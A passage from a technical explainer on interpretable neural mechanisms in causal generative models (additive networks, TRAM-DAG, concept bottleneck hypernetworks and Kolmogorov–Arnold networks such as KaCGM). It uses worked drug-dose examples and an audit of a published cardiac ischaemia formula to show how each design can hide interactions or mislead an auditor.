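The curve could have taken any shape, but it comes out as a straight line with a slope of 1.1, the same wrong estimate as in the linear equation. More data would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it. A partial dependence plot of an unrestricted network would show the same line, but another probe could find the harm because the network still represents it. The additive model leaves the harm out, so the only sign of it is in the residuals, where older patients on the larger dose score lower than the model predicts.

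The slope can also differ from the average effect. If doctors gave 2 units to half of the younger patients and a tenth of the older ones, the additive fit would return a slope of about 1.6, because it gives more weight to groups in which the dose varies more.

### From causal additive models to neural ones

The statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced generalized additive models in 1986. "Generalized" means that the sum may predict a transformed outcome, such as the log odds of recovery, instead of the outcome itself. Bühlmann, Peters and Ernest (2014), in *CAM*, used the additive form for every mechanism in a causal graph:

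$$x_j = \sum_{k \in \mathrm{pa}(j)} f_{j,k}(x_k) + u_j, \qquad E[f_{j,k}(x_k)] = 0$$

The noise follows a bell curve. Each contribution has to average zero, because otherwise one could add 5 to one contribution and subtract 5 from another without changing the sum. Bühlmann and colleagues chose this additive form partly because estimating a function of many variables takes far more data than estimating several functions of one variable.

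They mainly wanted to find the graph. If every curve is smooth and non-linear, no other graph with additive mechanisms of this kind can produce the same data, whereas several graphs usually can when the mechanisms are linear. Once the order of the variables is known, the remaining work is ordinary regression. When the graph is already known, additivity is therefore worth assuming only if it makes the mechanisms easier to read and estimate.

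In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) gave each input its own small network and trained the networks together. They describe the plots of these networks as "an exact description of how NAMs compute a prediction", which no plot of an unrestricted network with many inputs can be. How much accuracy the model lost depended on the data. In predicting deaths in intensive care, it scored 0.830 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.832 for an unrestricted network. In predicting Californian house prices, its typical error was 14% larger than the unrestricted network's.

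Di Cecco found a similar loss of accuracy on the housing data, with squared error about 35% higher, and attributed it mainly to latitude and longitude, which affect prices jointly. On three small clinical datasets, with between 303 and 768 patients, the additive networks all did better than the unrestricted one. With so few patients, an unrestricted network can learn interactions that are only noise.

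Di Cecco also turned the swapping check into a penalty on interactions during training. On the housing data, a light penalty removed 91% of the measured interaction and raised the squared error only from 0.370 to 0.378. Removing nearly all of it raised the error to 0.470. The interactions that can be removed with the smallest rise in error are those that contribute least to average accuracy, and these would include a harmful interaction confined to a few patients.

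A curve can show exactly how a variable contributes to a model's prediction without showing what that variable causes. Di Cecco recounts a well-known case in which an additive model of pneumonia patients predicted a lower risk of death for those with asthma. The pattern came from how hospitals triaged patients, and doctors could see the odd result in the plot and question it. A causal generative model could represent treatment as a variable between asthma and death, if the hospital had recorded it.

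*Neural Additive Models for Location Scale and Shape* (Thielmann and Kneib, 2023) uses additive networks to model the whole distribution of the outcome, where earlier versions predicted only its average. *BAM* (2026) restricts each curve to a compact formula, because a free-form curve can be hard to interpret even when plotted. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks with no hidden layers are also additive in the parents.

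### When the parents are related

The plots are trustworthy only if the data determine each curve, and strongly related parents prevent that. Suppose kidney function equals 130 minus age in every patient. Consider two additive models:

- In the first model, the response falls by 0.1 points per year of age, and kidney function has no effect.
- In the second model, the response falls by 0.3 points per year of age and by 0.2 points for each unit of kidney function.

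For a patient who is one year older, the second model subtracts 0.3 for age and adds back 0.2 for the lost kidney function, so it also predicts a fall of 0.1. The two models fit every record equally well. But an auditor looking at the second model's plots would conclude that healthy kidneys hinder recovery.

Statisticians call it concurvity when some combination of curves, one for each parent, cancels out across the data. The relation between the parents needn't be linear. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) simulated an input $Z$ with a bell-curve distribution and a second input equal to its absolute value $|Z|$. The two are uncorrelated, but a network given only $Z$ can learn to compute $|Z|$, so an additive model can split the effect between the inputs in any proportion. A model can also give two almost identical inputs nearly opposite curves, as happened in a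 simulation in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025).

Siems and colleagues propose penalising correlation between the fitted contributions, which removes most of the cancelling with little loss of accuracy. However, when two inputs are identical, the penalised model uses one and ignores the other, and which one it uses depends on the random starting weights. When the inputs had a correlation of 0.9, the model picked the true cause more often than not. This is a problem for a causal generative model, because the graph may show arrows from both parents, and the penalty can erase the effect of one of them to make the plots easier to read.

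*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) simulates an outcome with three direct causes, $X_1$, $X_5$ and $X_6$. Replacing $X_5$ with its own cause, $X_3$, raised the test error only from 0.528 to 0.539, and the plots then showed an effect of $X_3$ instead. The paper recommends giving experts several good models to compare. A known graph helps in this case because it shows that $X_3$ is not a parent of the outcome, but it does not help with age and kidney function if both are parents.

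Instability is possible but not certain. On the housing data, Di Cecco compared four ways of fitting an additive model, including one built from decision trees, and found that their curves largely agreed. An auditor can run a similar check by training the same model from several starting points and drawing the curves on one chart, as Agarwal and colleagues do, with shading to show where data are plentiful. Disagreement is a clear warning, but the curves may still share a bias of the method even if they agree.

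### Adding pairwise terms

The obvious repair for a missing interaction is to add terms that depend on two parents at once:

$$m(\mathrm{pa}) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

An auditor can view each two-parent term as a heat map. A single term for age and dose can represent the split mechanism exactly. But *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) notes that $D$ inputs have $D(D-1)/2$ pairs, so ten parents produce 45 heat maps and twenty produce 190. Builders usually keep only some of these. One method that Zhang and colleagues describe first fits the single-parent curves, then repeatedly adds the pair that most reduces the remaining error. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) trains the whole model at once, without a separate selection step, and reports plots that make sense on four datasets.

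Pairwise terms also create an ambiguity, because a heat map can include the effect of either parent alone. The standard solution requires each heat map to average zero along both of its axes. For the drug, with dose independent of age, this gives the dose curve a slope of 1.1. The heat map then adds 0.9 per unit for younger patients and subtracts 2.1 per unit for older ones. The model is now correct, but an auditor who looks only at the dose curve still sees a drug that helps. To see that it harms older patients, the auditor must add the effects from both plots, 1.1 − 2.1 = −1.

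Models with only single-parent and pairwise terms cannot represent interactions among more than two parents. One example is the drug that harms only patients who are over 65, have kidney disease and take a certain second medicine. If dose is independent of these traits, the best model with every pairwise term would still predict that these patients gain about 1.7 points per unit of dose, when they actually lose 1 point per unit.

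### TRAM-DAG

Sick and Dürr's TRAM-DAG lets the builder choose, arrow by arrow, how much flexibility to allow. "TRAM" stands for transformation model and "DAG" for directed acyclic graph, a causal graph without loops. Each mechanism has the form

$$F(x \mid \mathrm{pa}) = F_U\big(h(x \mid \mathrm{pa})\big)$$

The left side is the proportion of cases with these parent values whose outcome is at most $x$, and $F_U$ is the distribution of the noise. The function $h$ always increases with $x$ and, as in other flows, converts a continuous outcome into its noise value. Its inverse, $h^{-1}$, generates data.

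Sick and Dürr build $h$ as the sum of an intercept and shifts. The intercept sets the shape of the distribution. For continuous variables, it is a Bernstein polynomial, a weighted sum of smooth bumps whose weights increase from left to right so the sum always increases. For ordered categories, it is a list of cut points.

| Term | Form | What an auditor can read |
|---|---|---|
| Simple intercept | $h_I(x)$, the same for all parent values | One rising curve |
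| Linear shift | $\beta x_j$ | One coefficient |
| Complex shift | $\gamma(x_j)$, computed by a network | One curve for that parent |
| Complex intercept | $h_I(x)$ with weights that a network computes from the parents | No single curve or coefficient; the shape can change with every combination of parents |

The logistic noise distribution makes the shifts interpretable, because $h$ then equals the log odds that the outcome is at most $x$. Suppose the drug has a linear shift with $\beta = -0.7$. Since exp(−0.7) is about 0.5, each extra unit halves the odds of a score at or below any given threshold. A patient with a 50% chance of scoring 10 or less would have a 33% chance after another unit. If the same patient had a 20% chance of scoring 8 or less, that chance would fall to 11%. The odds change by the same factor at every threshold and every age. A positive coefficient here means lower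 scores. The developers' own software, described on PyPI's *tramdag* page, subtracts shifts for ordered categories where the paper adds them, so those coefficients have the opposite sign.

A TRAM-DAG with a simple intercept and shifts is the reverse of the split mechanism. It is additive in the parents on the log-odds scale, but its noise generally isn't additive, because the noise passes through the curve $h_I^{-1}$ to reach the outcome. Because it is additive in the parents, it can't represent the split mechanism. A linear shift for dose moves every patient in the same direction, and a complex shift can reverse direction at a particular dose but not at a particular age. Only a complex intercept that takes age and dose together allows the reversal at 65, but it removes the readable coefficient.

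Sick and Dürr tested whether training recovers known effects. They simulated 40,000 cases of three continuous variables, in which $x_1$ influences $x_2$ and both influence $x_3$.

- **All effects linear.** The true coefficients were 2, −0.2 and 0.3, and the estimates were 1.98, −0.21 and 0.26. The last implies an odds ratio of 1.30 instead of 1.35.
- **One curved effect.** The effect of $x_2$ on $x_3$ followed $0.75\arctan(5(x_2+0.12))$, which rises steeply near zero and flattens on both sides. A complex shift matched the curve well, and the two linear coefficients came out at 2.07 and −0.203.
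- **A needlessly flexible fit.** The true effect of $x_2$ was a straight line, but the model used a complex shift. The fitted curve was roughly straight, with small deviations that Sick and Dürr attribute to limited training time and data. The observational and interventional distributions still matched closely.

The last result is reassuring because a builder loses little by allowing too much flexibility, but an auditor should not read meaning into small wiggles. In all three tests, the model was flexible enough to represent the truth. Too little flexibility is more dangerous, as an example on the software page shows. On synthetic stroke records in which the effect of treatment varies with age, the true average effect was 10.4 percentage points. A model with only linear shifts estimated 7.6, and a flexible one estimated 10.1.

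Sick and Dürr recommend starting with a flexible model and simplifying it as long as the fit to held-out data barely worsens. This guards against large mistakes, but it may still remove an interaction that affects few patients, because doing so barely changes the fit.

The choice of term has already affected a medical result. In *Estimating Individualized Treatment Effects in Acute Ischemic Stroke with Causal Transformation Models*, Herzog, Dürr and colleagues (2026) trained a TRAM-DAG on the records of 1,275 stroke patients to estimate who benefits from thrombectomy, the mechanical removal of a blood clot. They then applied it to 500 patients from a randomised trial. The model estimated that thrombectomy raised the chance of a good outcome by an average of 10.8 percentage points, compared with 13.5 in the trial, a difference well within the trial's margin of error. Its absolute predictions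 were too optimistic, since it predicted a 38% chance of a good outcome for untreated patients and 19% had one.

Every patient had a positive estimated benefit. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that their model forces this, because treatment enters as a linear shift, so the model could not have identified a patient whom thrombectomy harms. They followed published advice for datasets of this size and plan to try varying effects when they have more data. The estimated benefits differ between patients only because the same odds ratio changes different starting chances by different amounts. An odds ratio of 2, for example, raises a 50% chance by 17 points and a 10% chance by 8. The largest estimated benefits therefore go to patients with middling chances of a good outcome. Herzog and colleagues also checked that treated patients with better predicted outcomes did better in the trial. This supports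 the model's prognosis for treated patients, but not its estimates of who benefits from treatment.

### What the odds ratio means under an intervention

Sick and Dürr interpret exp(β) causally, as the factor by which the odds change when someone raises a parent by one unit. They add that the other parents need not stay constant and "may also change upon the intervention". This added claim is wrong whenever the raised parent also affects the outcome through another parent.

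Their own simulated system is a counterexample. The mechanisms with linear effects are

$$h(x_2 \mid x_1) = h_I(x_2) + 2x_1, \qquad h(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2) = h_I(x_3) - 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2$$

To keep the arithmetic simple, let the intercept for $x_2$ be $x_2$ itself. Raising $x_1$ by one unit, with the noise unchanged, lowers $x_2$ by 2. The log odds for $x_3$ change by −0.2 directly and by 0.3 × (−2) = −0.6 through $x_2$, a total of −0.8. This multiplies the odds by exp(−0.8), or about 0.45. The coefficient for $x_1$ alone gives exp(−0.2), or about 0.82, which is correct only if $x_2$ is held fixed. Sick and Dürr's derivation of the odds ratio holds the other parent fixed.

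To support the causal reading, they also raised $x_1$ by one unit in the simulator and counted how often $x_2$ was at or below −1. The odds rose by a factor of 7.74, close to the true value of exp(2), or 7.39. But the experiment doesn't test the disputed claim, because $x_2$ has only one parent in this system, so no other parent could have changed.

A second problem arises even when the other parents stay fixed. Odds ratios change when one averages over other causes of the outcome, which can happen even without confounding (Whitcomb and Naimi, 2021). Suppose a treatment multiplies everyone's odds of recovery by 4. Half of the patients are frail and have a 20% chance of recovery without treatment, and half are robust and have an 80% chance. Treatment raises these chances to 50% and 94%. Across all patients, recovery rises from 50% to 72%, an odds ratio of 2.6. Both odds ratios are correct,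 but 4 describes the effect for patients with given parent values, while 2.6 describes the effect across the population.

An auditor who compares exp(β) with the odds ratio in a trial report may therefore find that they differ even when the model is perfect. Jann and Karlson (2023) define a marginal odds ratio for comparisons at the population level. With a causal generative model, the auditor can compute this ratio by simulating both interventions and letting every downstream variable respond. The result captures the total effect, while the coefficient is still useful for describing a single arrow in the causal graph.

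### Linear equations with coefficients from a network

Another design keeps the equations linear and lets the coefficients vary from case to case. A concept bottleneck model first uses a network to predict readable concepts, such as "smoker" or "bronchitis", from a raw input such as an X-ray. It then bases its final prediction on the concepts. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, arrange the concepts in a causal graph and compute each one from its parents:

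$$V_i = \sum_{j \in \mathrm{pa}(i)} \theta_{ij} V_j, \qquad \theta_i = r_i(U_i), \qquad U_i = g(X)_i$$

For each concept, the network $g$ turns the raw input $X$ into a list of numbers $U_i$ that serves as the noise. A second network, $r_i$, turns those numbers into coefficients. Networks like $r_i$, which produce the parameters of another model, are called hypernetworks.

For one patient, the equation is easy to read. It can also represent the split mechanism, with a dose coefficient of 2 for a 40-year-old and −1 for a 70-year-old. A doctor who saw the −1 for a patient would have a reason to stop. But De Felice and colleagues prove that the model can approximate any function for any graph, which no set of fixed linear equations can do. The extra flexibility must come from the networks that set the coefficients.

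De Felice and colleagues' results show how much predictive information those networks can carry. On a simulated medical dataset, an ordinary concept bottleneck with a linear final step predicted shortness of breath with 71.2% accuracy, and their model reached 71.4%. When they removed some of the concepts, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 56.0%, while theirs fell only to 70.8%. They present this as a strength, since their model can use information from the input that the concepts leave out. It also means that an auditor who examines only the readable variables can miss much of what determines the prediction.

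The coefficients may not be effects, either. Suppose a patient aged 70 took 2 units and scored 6, and the equation has one term for being 65 or over, coded as 1, and one for dose. Coefficients of 8 and −1 fit this score (8 − 2 = 6), but so do 2 and 2 (2 + 4 = 6). The first pair implies that another unit would harm this patient, and the second that it would help. If all patients shared the same coefficients, other patients' records could be used to tell which pair was right. Here the coefficients can differ for every patient, and each patient appears only once. The networks' tendency to treat similar inputs alike may favour one pair, but the training objective does not require the right one. De Felice and colleagues claim only to approximate the outcomes of the true functions, not to identify the functions themselves.

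In tests of interventions, replacing a wrongly predicted concept with its recorded value improved later predictions more than it did in rival models. This checks the model at values that occurred, not at doses a patient never took. In a simulated hiring example, fixing whether an applicant counts as "qualified" reduced the influence of attractiveness on the decision to exactly zero. That guarantee is valuable, but it comes from a missing arrow in the graph, so it would also hold with opaque mechanisms.

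An auditor could usefully plot the dose coefficient against age for all patients and check whether its sign reverses, but the derivatives of any differentiable network also give a slope for every patient. The linear equation makes calculating those derivatives unnecessary and guarantees that the slope is the same at every dose while the raw input stays fixed. Explaining why the coefficient is 2 for one patient and −1 for another still requires understanding a neural network.

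## Kolmogorov–Arnold networks as mechanisms

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) can represent interactions between parents, yet it consists entirely of curves that an auditor can plot. Each connection carries a learned function of one variable, and the units only sum their inputs. A KAN with no hidden layer is an additive model, so like other additive models it cannot represent the drug's harm to older patients. Adding a hidden layer lets it represent that harm but makes the curves harder to interpret.

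Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced the modern version of Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) in *KAN* (2024). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, counts KANs among the most radical departures from standard network designs. Almodóvar and colleagues use a KAN for every mechanism in their causal generative model, KaCGM.

### One-variable curves and addition

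In 1957 the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold showed that one can build any continuous function of $n$ variables, on a bounded region, from one-variable functions and addition:

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_{k=1}^{2n+1} G_k\big(g_{k,1}(x_1) + g_{k,2}(x_2) + \dots + g_{k,n}(x_n)\big)$$

The inner functions $g_{k,1}$ to $g_{k,n}$ each transform one variable. The formula adds up the results, passes each sum through an outer function $G_k$, and adds again. Multiplication shows how this can work, since

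$$xy = \tfrac14 (x+y)^2 - \tfrac14 (x-y)^2$$

The right-hand side uses only sums and squares, yet it produces an interaction. For 3 and 5, it gives 64/4 − 4/4 = 15.

The theorem had little influence on machine learning for decades, because the inner functions it guarantees can be so jagged, even fractal, that no network could learn them from data. Liu and colleagues instead use smooth curves, with as many layers and units as the problem needs rather than exactly two layers and $2n+1$ sums. They expect most functions in science to have a smooth representation of this kind, but a given mechanism may not.

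Each curve has the form

$$\phi(x) = w_b\, b(x) + w_s \sum_i c_i B_i(x), \qquad b(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The $B_i$ are B-splines, smooth bumps spaced along a grid, each zero outside its own short stretch. Training adjusts the height $c_i$ of each bump, which changes the curve only within that bump's stretch. The baseline $b(x)$ is a fixed curve that is nearly flat for very negative inputs and nearly a straight line for large positive ones. A curve with ten grid intervals has 13 bumps and two scale factors, so 15 numbers describe it. A response mechanism with two parents and five hidden units has 15 such curves, or 225 numbers, compared with roughly 100,000 weights in Chao and colleagues' diffusion mechanism.

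The splines affect what the network predicts for interventions outside the recorded range. If nobody took more than 2 units, the spline's bumps end soon after 2. For do(dose = 10) they are all zero, and the curve returns only the baseline, which rises or falls at the rate $w_b$. That rate was set in training to help fit doses between 0 and 2, so it is not evidence about the effect of a dose of 10. Replacing the curve with a formula changes the extrapolation again, possibly by a lot, even if the two agree on every recorded dose.

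### Why depth makes the curves harder to read

The split mechanism needs only one hidden unit. Let the dose curve be the dose itself, and let the age curve be 0 below 65 and 10 from 65 upwards. The hidden unit adds them:

$$h = \text{dose} + A(\text{age})$$

For doses up to 2, younger patients have values of $h$ between 0 and 2 and older patients have values between 10 and 12. The outer curve can then treat the two groups separately. It returns $10 + 2h$ on the lower stretch and $18 - h$ on the upper one. A 70-year-old on 2 units has $h = 12$ and a predicted score of 6, as the split mechanism requires. (A spline cannot jump, so a trained network would replace the step at 65 with a steep climb.)

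Each of this network's three curves is simple, but an auditor who looked only at the dose curve, a rising straight line, would conclude that more of the drug is better for everyone. The harm appears only where the outer curve falls, and to interpret that part the auditor has to work out which patients reach it.

The direction of the dose curve means nothing by itself either. If we replace the curve with minus the dose, keep the age curve, and have the outer curve return $10 - 2h$ for younger patients and $h - 2$ for older ones, every prediction stays the same but the dose curve now falls. Ordinary networks have the same problem with their weights. Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Symbolic-KAN* that the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem does not give unique inner and outer functions, so there may be no single correct set of curves to find.

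Additional layers nevertheless have a purpose. Liu and colleagues give the example

$$\exp\big(\sin(x_1^2 + x_2^2) + \sin(x_3^2 + x_4^2)\big)$$

Three layers of smooth curves can represent this function exactly, with one layer each for the squares, the sines and the exponential, but two layers may not be able to. Someone who keeps the network shallow to make it readable may therefore get jagged curves or a poor fit.

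Writing a deep KAN as one formula means substituting each layer's curves into the next, so the expression grows quickly. Faroughi and colleagues say the result can be as opaque as a standard network. In an extreme case, Alves (2026) reconstructed all 884,736 curves in the feed-forward part of a small language model in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, and found that 87.8% were clearly non-linear and only 0.4% were inactive. Pruning could remove the least active 20–25% with almost no loss in performance, but that still leaves more than 660,000 curves. A mechanism for tabular data is far smaller, but one with four parents and five hidden units still has 25 curves, and the inputs to five of them are sums that don't correspond to anything a doctor has measured.

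### Simplifying a KAN by hand

Liu and colleagues expect users to shrink a KAN before interpreting it. They demonstrate this with a hypothetical user who does not know that the data were generated by $\exp(\sin(\pi x) + y^2)$.

The user starts with five hidden units and trains with two penalties. One penalises the average size of each curve's output, and the other, based on entropy, favours a few large curves over many small ones. Four of the hidden units end up contributing almost nothing, and the software deletes them. Three curves remain, which look like a sine, a parabola and an exponential. The user tells the software to replace them with those functions, or asks it for suggestions. Because a learned curve may be a shifted or stretched version of the familiar one, the software fits

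$$y \approx c\, f(ax + b) + d$$

for each chosen function $f$. It then trains the remaining constants until the error is practically zero and returns the true formula, with 3.14 in place of π.

The data here followed a short exact formula whose parts matched the network's structure. Hospital records may not, so a model builder needs a way to decide whether a simplified mechanism is still acceptable.

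### How KaCGM builds and simplifies a mechanism

KaCGM, by Almodóvar and colleagues, is an additive noise model. Each continuous variable equals the output of a KAN plus noise, so subtracting that output from the observed value recovers a patient's noise.

1. Train a separate KAN for each variable, with its parents as inputs, to reduce the squared error plus a penalty on complexity. The search covers networks with no hidden units or five, and grids of 1, 5 or 10 intervals.
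2. Compute the residuals on the records and fit a distribution to them. New cases draw their noise from this distribution.
3. Among the networks that a statistical test cannot distinguish from the best one, choose the one with the fewest hidden layers, ideally none.
4. Prune connections that contribute little.
5. Replace the remaining curves with formulas built from polynomials, exponentials, trigonometric functions and the like.
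6. After each simplification, refit the distribution of the residuals and check the model again. Keep the simplification only if the results are no worse than before by more than a threshold that the user sets.

The checks in the last step compare generated records with real ones and test whether the inferred noise is independent of the parents.

Refitting the residuals is necessary because a simplified mechanism predicts less well. Suppose the original residuals had a standard deviation of 1, and a formula adds an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The new residuals then have a standard deviation of √1.25, or about 1.12, so the old noise would generate scores with too little spread. But refitting can also hide a mistake. If pruning removed the interaction between age and dose, the lost effect would move into the residuals, and refitting them could make the overall spread of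 scores look right again. The residuals would then depend on age and dose together, so the independence check is needed alongside the comparison of records.

Preferring shallow networks is sensible when the parents act separately. But, like simplifying a TRAM-DAG, it can remove an interaction that affects few patients. If a drug harms only 6 patients in 1,000, a dataset of that size is too small for a test to reject the additive network, and the harm would disappear from the model at step 3.

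For a discrete variable, KaCGM uses a logistic KAN, which converts the network's output into a probability for each category and leaves the noise implicit. The model can draw a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and pick the category whose share of that range contains it. If the probabilities of "worse", "unchanged" and "better" are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, then $u = 0.6$ gives "unchanged". Almodóvar and colleagues prove that this reproduces all interventional distributions if the probabilities are correct. As with the grades for the 100-metre run, a record of "unchanged" narrows the noise only to between 0.2 and 0.7.

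They also identify counterfactuals that can still be determined in a model with mixed variable types. If every variable downstream of the intervention is continuous and its noise can be recovered, the model returns a single value for each. A yes-or-no variable upstream, such as a diagnosis that precedes the prescription, doesn't prevent this because it keeps its recorded value.

Two related methods use KANs only to estimate how a treatment's effect varies between patients. *causalKANs* (Almodóvar, Apellániz and colleagues, 2025) converts existing neural estimators of treatment effects into KANs, then prunes and simplifies them into formulas. *KANITE* (Mehendale, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) uses KANs to estimate individual effects when there are several treatments. KaCGM also models the other variables in the graph, so it can estimate how the dose would change if patients were older.

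### How well KaCGM predicts

Almodóvar and colleagues first compared KaCGM with other models on 11 simulated systems of three to five variables, using 1,000 training cases for each. They then used a larger graph of 11 proteins from a study by Sachs and colleagues, drawing the variables without parents from real measurements and generating the rest with random equations. For the protein graph, the table shows how accurately a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, could tell generated cases from real ones, with 0.5 being chance.

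| Model | Counterfactual error, 11 simulated systems | Pooled test against the best model, 11 systems | Classifier accuracy, protein graph, additive noise | Classifier accuracy, protein graph, non-additive noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KaCGM | 0.051 | p = 0.061 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| KaCGM with no hidden layers | 0.047 | p = 0.055 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Classical additive noise model | 0.026 | best | 0.53 | 0.61 |
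| Causal normalizing flow | 0.039 | p < 0.001 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Diffusion model | 0.040 | p < 0.001 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The classical additive noise model tries several standard regression methods for each variable and keeps the best. On the simulated systems, its average counterfactual error was about half of KaCGM's. The pooled test, which combines observational, interventional and counterfactual measures, did not reject either version of KaCGM at the 5% level, and the paper describes their performance as close to the best. But the p-values, 0.061 and 0.055, were only just above the threshold, and failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. The test did reject the flow and the diffusion model because they did worse on other measures, although both had lower counterfactual errors than KaCGM. The counterfactual errors are therefore more useful than the pooled ranking to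 someone who mainly wants counterfactuals.

The simulated systems also suit KaCGM. The noise is additive in all 11, as Almodóvar and colleagues acknowledge, and six of the systems are entirely linear. Only three contain a mechanism in which the parents interact, such as

$$x_3 = 0.5\,x_1 x_2 + \frac{u_3}{\sqrt2}$$

This may be why removing the hidden layers did not worsen performance on average. An auditor can learn little from that average about mechanisms like the drug's, where the interaction matters most.

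KaCGM had a clearer advantage when the researchers turned one variable in each system into three categories. Its logistic KANs performed best on all the measures. The flow and the diffusion model had to treat the categories as numbers, with a little random noise added before training and rounding afterwards.

On the protein graph, non-additive noise made KaCGM's output much easier to recognise as artificial, raising classifier accuracy from 0.54 to 0.67, but it barely affected the flow's output. The additive noise assumption cannot explain the whole gap between the two models, because the classical model makes the same assumption and scored 0.61. About half of the gap therefore seems to come from the KANs or their tuning, although scores varied a lot between runs. KaCGM's counterfactual error was 0.035 with additive noise and 0.034 without, about twice the flow's in both cases.

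All of these scores are for the trained networks, before any formula is extracted. The simulated systems have known equations, so they would also be well suited to checking whether the extracted formulas match those equations.

### Auditing the formula for cardiac ischaemia

The published formula comes from a cardiovascular dataset and a graph that Almodóvar and colleagues assume to be correct. After pruning and formula replacement, the probability of cardiac ischaemia is

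$$\sigma\big(0.055a^2 + 0.173a + 0.031b^2 + 0.114b + 0.046s^2 + 0.155s + 0.743\,\text{diabetes} - 1.871\big)$$

Here $a$, $b$ and $s$ are age, body mass index and systolic blood pressure, each measured in standard deviations from the average. Diabetes is 1 or 0, and $\sigma$ converts log odds into a probability.

An auditor can start with a patient who is average in all three measurements, which makes every term except the last two zero. The risk is then σ(−1.871), or about 13%, without diabetes and σ(−1.128), or about 24%, with it. A cardiologist can say whether those figures are believable for the population. Diabetes multiplies every patient's odds by exp(0.743), or about 2.1. In a patient two standard deviations above average on all three measurements, it raises the risk from 39% to 57%. The odds ratio is the same for everyone because the builder chose an additive form, so it is not evidence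 that diabetes is equally harmful at every age.

The squared terms are more suspect. A parabola with a positive squared term has a minimum, and below it the risk rises as the measurement falls. If each measurement follows a bell curve, a small share of patients lies below the minimum, where the curve slopes in the wrong direction.

| Parent | Contribution to the log odds | Turning point, in standard deviations | Patients below it, for a bell curve |
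|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.055a² + 0.173a | −1.57 | 5.8% |
| Body mass index | 0.031b² + 0.114b | −1.84 | 3.3% |
| Systolic pressure | 0.046s² + 0.155s | −1.68 | 4.6% |

For someone without diabetes who is otherwise average, the formula predicts a risk of 13.3% at average age. As age decreases, the predicted risk falls to 11.8% at the turning point, then rises to 12.0% at two standard deviations below average age and 13.1% at three, almost the same as at average age.

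Almodóvar and colleagues write that the log odds increase "quadratically with both age and systolic pressure", and they find this consistent with clinical intuition. This fairly describes the upper part of the curve, where most patients are, but leaves out the turn at the lower end, where predicted risk rises as age falls. Within the recorded ages the error is probably small, since the rise from 11.8% to 12.0% would not change anyone's treatment. Applying the formula to people younger than the dataset covers would be more dangerous, because the predicted risk keeps climbing. A doctor might accept a similar turn for body mass index, since being underweight carries its own risks, but would have trouble explaining one for age.

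The data may not support the turn at all. Consider an exponential with the same slope and curvature at the average age:

$$0.272\,\big(e^{0.636a} - 1\big)$$

Within one standard deviation of the average age, the exponential differs from the age terms in the published formula by less than 0.015 in log odds, or about 0.2 percentage points of risk for an average patient, but it has no turning point. A program that fits formulas to a slightly different curve could easily choose the exponential, and the auditor would then see risk rising with age throughout. The published formula also has no margins of error, so the auditor can't tell whether 0.055 differs reliably from zero, and if it were zero, the turning point would disappear as well.

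The effects the paper derives from the formula also need careful interpretation. It reports that reducing body mass index from 35 to 20 lowers the log odds by 0.42, and calls this an average treatment effect. But the calculation changes one term and holds the others fixed, so it gives only the direct effect, like the partial dependence plot for age in the drug example. Losing that much weight would probably also lower a person's blood pressure, and perhaps their chance of diabetes, and both would reduce the risk further.

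A random forest could tell generated patients from real ones with an accuracy of roughly 0.76 to 0.84, depending on the model and the stage of simplification. Pruning made no noticeable difference to the fit, and replacing the curves with formulas made it slightly worse. KaCGM had the best scores among the models compared, but a classifier could usually recognise patients generated by any of them as artificial. The independence checks were less favourable to KaCGM than the comparison of generated and real records.

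Some of this mismatch may be harmless. If a hospital records age and blood pressure in whole numbers and the model generates decimals, a classifier can use that difference to tell real records from generated ones. The score also covers all the variables together, so the fault may lie in a mechanism other than the one for ischaemia. But this fit doesn't show that the low-dimensional formula is accurate, and "competitive" means only that the rival models did no better.

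The formula is short because the mechanism has no interactions or hidden layers. The model's interactive web page, *KaCGM*, lets users explore the effects of interventions with several versions of the model, but it gives full formulas only for the version with no hidden layers. For the others, whose mechanisms might contain interactions, it shows plots.

### Whether the same data give the same formula

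Training the same KAN twice may give different results, even before anyone extracts a formula. *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) reports training the same KAN from 468 random seeds, which set the starting values and the order of the training data. Most runs went well, but a few had very large validation errors. An ordinary network's results varied far less.

Extracting formulas adds another source of instability. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in the standard procedure, which considers each curve separately and picks the familiar function that fits it best. First, several functions often fit the same curve almost equally well once the program can shift and stretch them, like the parabola and the exponential for age, so a tiny change in the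 curve can alter the choice. Second, a function that fits its own curve well may still make the prediction inaccurate, because later curves magnify small errors in their inputs.

One proposed method chooses each function by testing it within the whole network. The program takes the most important curve that is still a spline, tries each of 25 functions in its place, briefly retrains the whole network each time, and keeps the function that gives the lowest overall error. Then it moves on to the next curve. Each trial takes 100 training steps, so each curve takes 2,500. This is practical for a mechanism with four curves, but one with hundreds would need hundreds of thousands of steps.

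They tested this on ten physics formulas from a standard benchmark. On one of them, the standard procedure had an average squared error of 1,310 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 2,210. Choosing functions in context reduced these to 0.74 and 0.39. They also varied the network's width, the strength of the penalty and the number of pruning rounds. The best method on each formula cut the standard procedure's median error by 13.6% to 99.8%.

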